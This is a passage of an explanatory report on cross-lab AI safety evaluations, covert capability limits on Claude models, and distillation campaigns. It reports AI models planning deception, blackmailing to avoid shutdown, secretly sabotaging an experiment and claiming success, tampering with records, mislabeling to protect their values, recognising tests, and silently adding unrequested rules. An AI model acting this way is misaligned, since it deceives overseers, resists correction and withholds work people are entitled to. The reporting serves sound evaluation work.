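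Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest average rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without, and o4-mini did about as poorly. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost the same, but their written reasoning differed in a way that matters for monitoring deception. When o3 planned to lie, its reasoning usually stated the plan openly. Opus 4 tended to use softer language, such as planning an explanation that "minimizes direct admission" of unauthorized changes.

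### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic focused on how models behave in long simulated situations with high stakes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that it looked at sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse the model. Sycophancy means agreeing with users too readily, even when they are wrong or in danger.

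No model from either company was egregiously misaligned, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. Engadget reported that o3 was also the only model that showed no sycophancy.

The other three OpenAI models were more willing than Claude to cooperate with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs, and IBTimes UK lists bomb recipes and help with planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic had given the models a system message that encouraged them to comply. The results are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have seen, but they are still relevant to misuse through the API, where any customer can write such a message.

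Both labs published findings that were unfavorable to themselves. Anthropic reported that an OpenAI model had beaten its flagship, and OpenAI attributed its own lead on jailbreak tests mostly to a faulty grader. This makes the reports more believable than the charts a lab publishes when it launches a model. Either lab may still have left out something worse, since neither had to publish everything it found.

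### What a rival's tests added

OpenAI already knew much of what Anthropic told it. Its own tests had shown that the reasoning models were more robust, and it had reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. It described Anthropic's misuse findings as broadly in line with work it was already doing. Such findings are valuable partly because a company with no interest in playing them down confirmed them.

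Some of Anthropic's tests were new to OpenAI, though. OpenAI valued the scenarios on whistleblowing, "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior" because they covered situations outside its usual benchmarks. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that designing these scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore. After cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment that severe. A rival might not have caught it either, but a second set of tests would at least have had different blind spots.

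OpenAI also learned from testing another company's model that its own grader could mistake tactful answers for harmful ones. This error may do little damage when a developer tests models that refuse bluntly, but Claude's different manner made it much easier to see.

Comparisons between the companies' models are less reliable. OpenAI did not aim for an exact comparison, because each lab knew its own models better. OpenAI's red team had found the conversations in the conflict test by attacking the company's own models, and then replayed them to Claude. This gave Claude an advantage, because each conversation had already worked on at least one OpenAI model. OpenAI had also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller models.

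To keep the main comparison fair, OpenAI also left out the "developer message", which its models accept in addition to the system message and for which Claude had no equivalent. OpenAI therefore tested its own models without a protection that a careful app builder would use. With the developer message included, o3 scored above 0.98 on the tutor test and GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75.

Some models identified the scenarios as tests. In one, o3 wrote that an impossible task was "likely a honeypot" and that it therefore must not cheat. A model that behaves well for that reason might behave differently once deployed. Neither lab was trying to estimate how often its rival's models misbehave in ordinary use, and the rates in these scenarios can't be used for that.

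### Testing by consent

The exercise shows that two close competitors can set aside their commercial terms when both want to. It required no new law and little new technology, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run. It also weakens the claim that letting a rival test a model is too risky, since Anthropic let OpenAI use far more intrusive prompts than a typical benchmark does.

But each lab could take part only because the other agreed. A company that expected bad results could have declined, offered only its safest models, or left its filters on, and the tester could not have made it turn them off. Simultaneous publication probably helped, because each lab held findings about the other and had something to lose by behaving unfairly. A university or a small developer can't offer a company like Anthropic that kind of exchange.

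Consent to one set of tests doesn't cover later ones. After August, OpenAI could still regrade the answers it had saved. But it needed working access to try new prompts or check whether the past-tense weakness persisted in later Claude models, and it may not have had that access.

OpenAI wrote of making "future iterations" easier and hoped the exercise would be a model for the industry. Anthropic's index of its alignment research lists no second joint exercise between August 2025 and July 2026. This is only weak evidence that the labs dropped the idea, because they may have tested each other privately or published elsewhere.

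### Testing rivals without a joint exercise

Anthropic kept testing other companies' models on its own, as it had before the exercise. In June 2025 it published a test in which a model is given information that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, compared with 80% for GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The rivals' results showed that the problem was not specific to Claude.

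In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for running tests of this kind, based on auditing agents it had adapted for the exercise with OpenAI. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. An AI model called the auditor acts it out with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the software tools. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception, so that people can review the worst cases first. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 leading models with 111 sets of instructions. The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 did worse.

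A good result for Claude on Petri, Anthropic's own test, deserves some suspicion because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which gives it more practice than its rivals at fixing what the test measures. But anyone can run Petri and check the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute has used the tool in its research. That version added 70 scenarios and results for newer models.

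Another comparison followed in July 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.

In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros. The training run finished normally but did not do what the team wanted, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. In another scenario, the founder of a failed start-up asks the model to tidy away records of a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself.

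The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which selected models secretly sabotaged the experiment or tampered with the company's records.

| Model | Developer | Secret sabotage | Record tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 11 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 | 8 |
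| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0 | 1 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true misbehavior rate of about 16%, by the method they use for their error bars. They also refined each scenario against particular models until it produced interesting failures, so a model may score low only because nobody looked for a version of the scenario that would make it misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worst on sabotage, was one of the models they used most in refining the scenarios. Its output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

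In their other main experiment, they asked models to label whether another AI had followed an instruction, and told them that a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases, but in only 16.7% when the training would have the opposite effect. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%. The examples involved values that Claude models tend to defend, so other models might fail on examples involving different values.

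A developer has a practical reason to want access to its rivals' models even when it isn't testing them, because it can use them as judges. If Claude biases its labels to protect behaviour it approves of, Anthropic needs a judge from another company to detect the bias. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the runs in the table. According to *Petri*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic averaged scores from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 when it compared Claude Mythos Preview with rival models on 362 Petri scenarios.

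Lynch and colleagues mention no special arrangement with the companies whose models they tested, so they presumably used ordinary access. Testing this way is quicker to organise than a joint exercise, and the companies can't veto the results. But the companies' outside filters presumably stay on, which makes it harder to tell whether caution comes from the model or the filters. A strict cap on a rival's requests would also rule out large studies, such as one in October 2025 for which Anthropic and its collaborators generated more than 300,000 queries to see how models from four developers weigh competing values.

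Ordinary access also leaves Anthropic exposed to its rivals' competing-use clauses. If Anthropic uses scores from GPT or Grok to help decide whether an unreleased Claude needs more training, OpenAI or xAI could object at any time to tests they have so far tolerated. Anthropic would be in a weak position to complain, because its own clause is broader than OpenAI's.

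## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: the restriction built into the model

When Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI, both companies knew they had lost access. In June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tried a less visible way to enforce its ban on building competing models. Customers kept their accounts and Claude kept answering, but Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude's help with some kinds of AI development without telling them when it did so. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days, after researchers reacted furiously.

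### The limit that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed the policy in a paragraph of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original wording. The limit applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread a training run across many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning.

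Anthropic wrote that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, but that a technical limit would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Risky requests about cybersecurity or biology set off Fable 5's visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. For frontier AI development, Fable 5 would keep answering, and Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness by methods such as these:

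- Prompt modification changes the text of a request, or adds instructions to it, before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, so that the developer can change how a model behaves without retraining all of it.

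Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they made up 0.1% of customers and sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would have affected about 3%.

In the original passage, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also assured users that Claude would "still respond helpfully". That is an odd description of answers Anthropic had deliberately made less effective.

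### Objections and reversal

The protests began within hours of the release, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Most of the anger was about the secrecy. A refusal wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but a weak answer that looks like a real attempt can waste weeks, because the researcher may build on bad code or drop a good idea when Claude's version of it doesn't work.

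Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this underhand way. But in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, though he found them frustrating.

Researchers also doubted that anyone could separate frontier development from other AI research. A safety team testing whether removing weapons information from the training data produces a safer model has to build pretraining software, which is the first example on Anthropic's list. A filter that checks only the code can't easily distinguish this team's work from a rival lab's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would weaken the model's help with AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. His complaint went further than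 the written policy, which concerned language models, but medical researchers couldn't check whether the hidden limit affected them.

Others saw an attempt to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends the restriction itself, even if Anthropic's motives were partly commercial, but calls the original method a serious mistake. This seems the fairest verdict, because Anthropic's contract already openly banned the same work, but customers who accepted that ban had not agreed to pay for secretly worse answers.

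Anthropic's safety argument was that Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic admits in the revised *System Card* (2026) that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its own tests gave only modest support for the concern. The underlying model performed well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research and development, and Anthropic had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress from AI. The argument was stronger by November, when METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A model that speeds up its own developer's work that much would presumably help a rival too.

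Anthropic had a separate reason for keeping the restriction secret. Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a filter notifies users when it is triggered, attackers can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

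The trade-off is real, but Anthropic had accepted visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, where a successful attacker could arguably do more harm. Hiding the limit also made false alarms harder to find, because users who didn't know the limit had been applied couldn't report it as a mistake.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests did. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Few people can have used the visible version that month, because the US export controls took Fable 5 offline on 12 June.

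Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. It now describes a classifier, a program that flags certain requests. What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Through the standard API, the customer by default gets a refusal with a category that gives the reason, but can choose to have flagged requests sent to another model automatically. The same test can therefore produce different results in the app and through the API.

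### What a hidden limit does to a score

Suppose a model normally solves 80% of tasks, but only 50% when the developer secretly limits it. An evaluator gives it a general benchmark of 200 tasks, 20 of which trigger the limit. The model solves 10 of those 20 and 144 of the other 180, for a total of 154 out of 200, or 77%.

The evaluator has no reason to find this suspicious. Even without a limit, a model that solves 80% of such tasks on average won't score exactly 80% every time. The usual margin of error for 200 tasks is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points either way, so any score between 74.5% and 85.5% would be unremarkable. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take nearly 700 tasks, and the evaluator would still have to know that the normal score was 80%.

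Now suppose the evaluator uses a benchmark for AI research, and 160 of its 200 tasks trigger the limit. The model solves 32 of the 40 unaffected tasks and 80 of the others, for a score of 56%. This is far outside the margin of error, but the evaluator can't tell that a limit caused it. Many models are better at some subjects than others, so the obvious conclusion is that this one is weak at AI research.

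That conclusion could be dangerous. One reason to run such a benchmark is to find out whether a model could speed up the development of more powerful AI. The hidden limit makes the model look less capable of this than it is, while the developer's own staff may be using the full version.

A visible notice lets the evaluator identify the affected tasks and choose how to count them, although the limit remains. In the table, the weaker fallback model is assumed to solve 65% of these tasks.

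| How the evaluator gets the score | General benchmark, 20 tasks affected | AI-research benchmark, 160 tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 80% |
| Hidden limit | 77% | 56% |
| Visible refusals, counted as failures | 72% | 16% |
| Visible fallback, weaker model's answers included | 78.5% | 68% |
| Affected tasks left out | 80% of 180 tasks | 80% of 40 tasks |

The third row shows how the API performs for a customer without a fallback, and the fourth shows how it performs with one. The last row covers the stronger model alone, but only on the 40 tasks that the filter didn't catch, so the margin of error grows to about 12 points. Those tasks may also be easier than the 160 it caught. The evaluator can therefore tell from the notice which results are missing, but not what they would have been.

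The general benchmark in this example overstates the problem with Fable 5. At Anthropic's estimated average of 0.03% of traffic, only about one 200-task benchmark in 17 would have contained an affected task. But an evaluator studying AI research would have chosen the tasks the limit was meant to catch, and an average over all of Claude's traffic doesn't show how many of those it would have affected.

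An evaluator who suspected a hidden limit could disguise the AI-research tasks as something else and see whether the score improved. But an attacker would try the same thing to get past the limit, and Anthropic could treat the test as bypassing a safeguard.

A hidden limit would also have confused tests for deliberate underperformance, which safety researchers call sandbagging. In the system card, Anthropic lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way Fable 5 could cause serious harm if its goals went wrong. If an evaluator had found Fable 5 doing suspiciously poor work on a rival's training software, the cause could have been a misaligned model or Anthropic's policy working as intended.

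### Testing with visible notices

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers handled Fable 5's visible filters before the export controls took the model offline. Most of the flagged questions in the article were about science and cybersecurity rather than AI development, but the testers faced the same choices about scoring.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The second method barely changed the score on its overall index, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the second method lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. As in the worked example, a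 broad average hid a large effect on one subject. But Vals AI could see the refusals, so readers did not have to attribute the drop to a weakness in science.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and those Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8%. When Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%.

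Separating the answers by model took some effort because Claude Code recorded a switch of models in its log rather than in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers would have missed the switch.

Benchmarks also trigger filters more often than ordinary use does. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. It included the Opus 4.8 answers in the score, which is reasonable for customers who want to know what they will get but less useful for measuring what Fable 5 can do.

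The software around the model can change how often it refuses. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* compared two harnesses, the programs that give a model its task and tools, on a later version of Fable. On one biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi but only 16.8% in Claude Code. If the refusals had been hidden, Pi would have looked like the worse harness.

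Some tests didn't happen because Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified test under that rule. The foundation keeps part of the test secret so that developers can't train on it, and making the model's filter visible doesn't resolve its conflict with the retention rule.

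### Fable 5.2 and limits set in training

Anthropic changed its approach again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. It held back some AI-research skills while training the model, instead of detecting requests and weakening the answers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), the model performs at about the level of the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 in the affected areas. These include designing language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips.

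According to Anthropic, the limits did not affect coding by AI agents, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. Anthropic also exempted interpretability research (the study of how models work inside), which answers one of the complaints from June. The company says it does not alter these skills while serving the model to customers.

The limits also apply to Mythos 5.2, the version for approved cybersecurity and biomedical organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two versions are the same underlying model with different cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An evaluator with access to Mythos 5.2 therefore can't use it to measure the AI-research skills that Anthropic held back.

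Users learned about the training limits from the launch announcement, but they get no notice with each answer because nothing changes from one request to the next. A small set of topics, including kernels for certain unusual chips, still triggers a visible fallback to Claude Opus 5. The API marks a blocked request as a refusal in the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger this category, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026).

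For someone testing the public product, a limit set in training is a much smaller problem than a hidden filter. Every customer gets the same model, so a score of 56% on an AI-research benchmark would correctly measure what Fable 5.2 can do, and a second team could reproduce it.

But the score would be a poor guide to what Anthropic can build. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Someone who had missed the announcement might conclude that Z.ai had overtaken Anthropic at building AI that does AI research. Forecasters who use public models to judge how soon AI could speed up its own development would make a similar mistake.

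Outsiders also can't check how precisely Anthropic applied the limits. They would need to compare Fable 5.2 with a copy trained without the limits, which only Anthropic could supply. KIberblick argues that the limits might also affect work that users regard as ordinary machine learning, since nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly where the boundary is.

### The sabotage complaints of November 2026

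Two weeks after the release, some users began to accuse Claude of sabotaging their work. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on 24 November that Claude models undermined machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built a tool that sent such work to competitors' models instead.

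Another developer, known online as Astropulse, posted a comparison of two small models. Claude had supervised the training of one for 24,000 steps, and Google's Gemini Neon had trained the other for only 4,000. Astropulse then asked Gemini to inspect other projects, and Gemini reported that Claude had actively decided to slow down the developer's tools.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He attributed part of the alarm to screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card. He wrote that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and follows them too rigidly. He added that this also happened with Opus 5.5, which did not have the new training limits, and that users could ask Claude to list its rules and remove the unnecessary ones.

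The evidence for sabotage is weak. Astropulse's comparison involved one project, and a rival's model did the inspection. Breunig had not seen anyone publish complete logs or a repeatable experiment. A confession from Claude is also weak evidence, because models tend to apologise when an annoyed user accuses them, even if they made a good choice.

Breunig also had a more ordinary explanation for some of the trouble. In his own experiments, Claude would treat a passing remark as an instruction and silently change several settings before the next run. He largely fixed this by telling Claude to change one thing at a time, and he had similar problems with GPT and GLM models. This doesn't rule out a problem specific to Claude, but it makes a ruined experiment poor evidence of deliberate sabotage of competitors.

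Another complaint was unrelated to building AI models that compete with Claude. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, wanted filters for race and IQ. He says Claude silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences. If that is accurate, Claude departed from its instructions without reporting it, which is a serious fault even if one dislikes his product. The person receiving the work would find it hard to tell this from a hidden safeguard.

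An evaluator could distinguish between some of these explanations by giving Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and a rival's model the same machine-learning tasks, along with equally difficult tasks from another field. Each model would attempt every task many times, and the evaluator would keep the complete logs and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If only Fable 5.2 did unusually badly, and only on machine learning, the training limits would be the likely cause. If both Claude models struggled in both fields, overcaution would be a better explanation. Some tasks would probably trigger the "frontier_llm" filter, and the evaluator would have to report those separately.

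Such a test would also be the best way to look for similar limits in other developers' models, since a developer could impose one without announcing it. But a poor score wouldn't prove that the developer had deliberately limited the model. If a model's weights are open, the developer can't secretly change the answers of a downloaded copy, but it could still have limited the model during training.

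## Distillation: the main reason given for tight access

Anthropic set limits on Fable 5 to try to stop rivals from using Claude for engineering work. Developers also worry about distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. This is the main reason they give for controlling access tightly.

### Why copying pays

To copy a model by distillation, a developer collects its replies through the API, discards the poor ones, and trains another model to produce text like the rest. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, said in Senate testimony that Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for tasks such as image and speech recognition. Labs now commonly use it to create training data.

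The copier avoids much of the original developer's expense in finding out which training methods work, running failed experiments, and hiring experts to write and grade examples. It pays API prices for finished answers instead. Anthropic points out that the copier still needs advanced chips to do this at scale.

A model's replies are more useful for copying it if they include its reasoning. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and the second scored 71.8%. The second model failed about 44% more tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much either model gained from Claude, which would require a score for the same model trained without Claude's text.

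Developers also have a safety argument. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have released distilled models with near-frontier abilities but without comparable safeguards. Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. If Zhipu or anyone else publishes the weights, no one can recall them. This is a better reason for tight access than lost sales, because the people harmed by a cyberattack may have nothing to do with either company.

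### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic published figures for three Chinese labs in February and for a much larger campaign in September.

| Who Anthropic holds responsible | Reported | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | more than 13 million |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | September | more than 151 million |

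Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The Alibaba campaign ran from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. It used more than 3,500 accounts and averaged roughly 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists this as one of seven campaigns Anthropic had detected since February. It also reports that Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding their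 own users' conversations into Claude, including sensitive material from large companies.

OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign against its models on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators had been trying since at least early July to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for that link.

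The US government took the developers' side. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, blamed organisations based mainly in China for deliberate distillation on an industrial scale, as WYSU (2026) reported. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory also listed which US models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

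Outsiders can't check the exact totals because the developers hold the account records, but the general charge is credible. Anthropic and OpenAI both named Moonshot, and Google's security researchers documented similar attempts against Gemini, as Just Security notes. Thousands of unrelated customers would also be unlikely to switch to a new Claude model as suddenly as MiniMax did.

### China's reply, and how much copying explains

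China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the day after the advisory. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of protecting a monopoly, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

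The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic also calls it a legitimate method. The dispute is about permission. A US company breaks no rule by distilling a Chinese model whose licence allows it, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts forbid using their models' outputs to train competing models. In Xinhua's report, the spokesperson doesn't address the alleged fraudulent accounts.

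People who accept that the copying happened still disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. The US agencies called it the core of the six companies' development strategy. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim that it was part of the reason for their rapid progress, as Just Security reports. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

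Anthropic attributed about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, so copying from Claude probably didn't matter equally to both. But some of DeepSeek's copying may have gone undetected, or it may have relied more on other US models. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

A developer has a commercial reason to prevent copying even if it saves a rival only a few months. The safety argument depends more on how much copying helps, because restrictions do little good if Chinese labs would soon reach the same capabilities without copying.

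### How the developers defend their models

Some defences depend on who the customer is, such as Anthropic's identity checks and its ban on commercial access in China and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The ban applies however a customer uses Claude, so it presumably also excludes a safety researcher in Beijing who wants to send 200 prompts. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so researchers in San Francisco can test them without asking permission.

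Developers also search traffic for patterns that ordinary customers don't produce, share technical evidence with one another and close whole networks of linked accounts. OpenAI has closed up to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

Developers also limit what answers reveal, mainly by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents this as a cyber safety measure. In OpenAI's tests, student models trained on exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tasks than those trained on summaries. When OpenAI tried to extract the hidden reasoning from its own models, its success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

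Anthropic announced on 12 October that early evidence showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. The figure seems to cover only reasoning. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower". A copier could still train on the answers and summaries, and the model that Anthropic trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Anthropic also can't count copying that it hasn't noticed. Even so, a tenfold reduction in the most valuable material is a large gain.

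Anthropic reportedly turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, giving up meaningful revenue. This makes its concern about copying more believable, though a company can also profit in the long run by turning away customers who want to replace it.

### What the defences cost testers

The false alarms in Khilar's monitoring experiment showed that an honest evaluator can look a lot like someone copying a model. The table compares the signs of copying that Anthropic has described with the traffic a large evaluation would produce.

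| Sign of copying | Would a large evaluation show it? |
|---|---|
| Many requests with the same structure | Yes, because a benchmark keeps its wording fixed so that scores are comparable. |
| Focus on coding, reasoning and tool use | Often, because buyers and safety researchers care about the same skills. |
| Sudden move to a newly released model | Yes. Testers want results in the first few days. |
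| Requests to write out reasoning | Sometimes, especially in tests for deception. |
| Using the model to grade answers | Often. |
| False identities and coordinated fake accounts | No, if the evaluator uses its own name. |

Query volume is an imperfect way to tell distillation from research. Anthropic's 2025 study of competing values used 300,000 queries, twice the number of exchanges the company attributed to DeepSeek. The study spread its queries over four developers' models, but even a quarter of them would be half of DeepSeek's total. A cap low enough to stop DeepSeek would therefore interfere with some serious research, although a cap aimed at MiniMax or Alibaba would not.

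Anthropic says its filter against reasoning extraction has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. At that rate, an evaluation of 100,000 requests would have fewer than 100 blocked by mistake, if evaluators' requests resembled everyone else's. A team studying deception would probably have more, because it has good reason to ask about the model's reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by filters this accurate, and accounts that repeatedly trigger the reasoning-extraction filter face tighter usage limits. The blocks may be easy to spot, because according to Fable 5's original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), interventions against distillation would be visible to the user, unlike the hidden limits on AI development.

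Losing the full reasoning is a bigger problem. O'Shei objects that customers pay for those tokens and need them to see when an AI agent has stopped following orders, sometimes before it does any damage. Apollo Research, for example, needed access to GPT-5.5's reasoning to find signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

Protecting the reasoning also restricts some experiments. If a customer edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it. Customers who opened Anthropic API accounts after 31 August can't edit Claude's conversation history at all with certain new models. Testers often replay a conversation with one detail changed to see whether the model behaves differently. They can still do this with OpenAI's models, but the model loses its earlier reasoning, which could affect the result.

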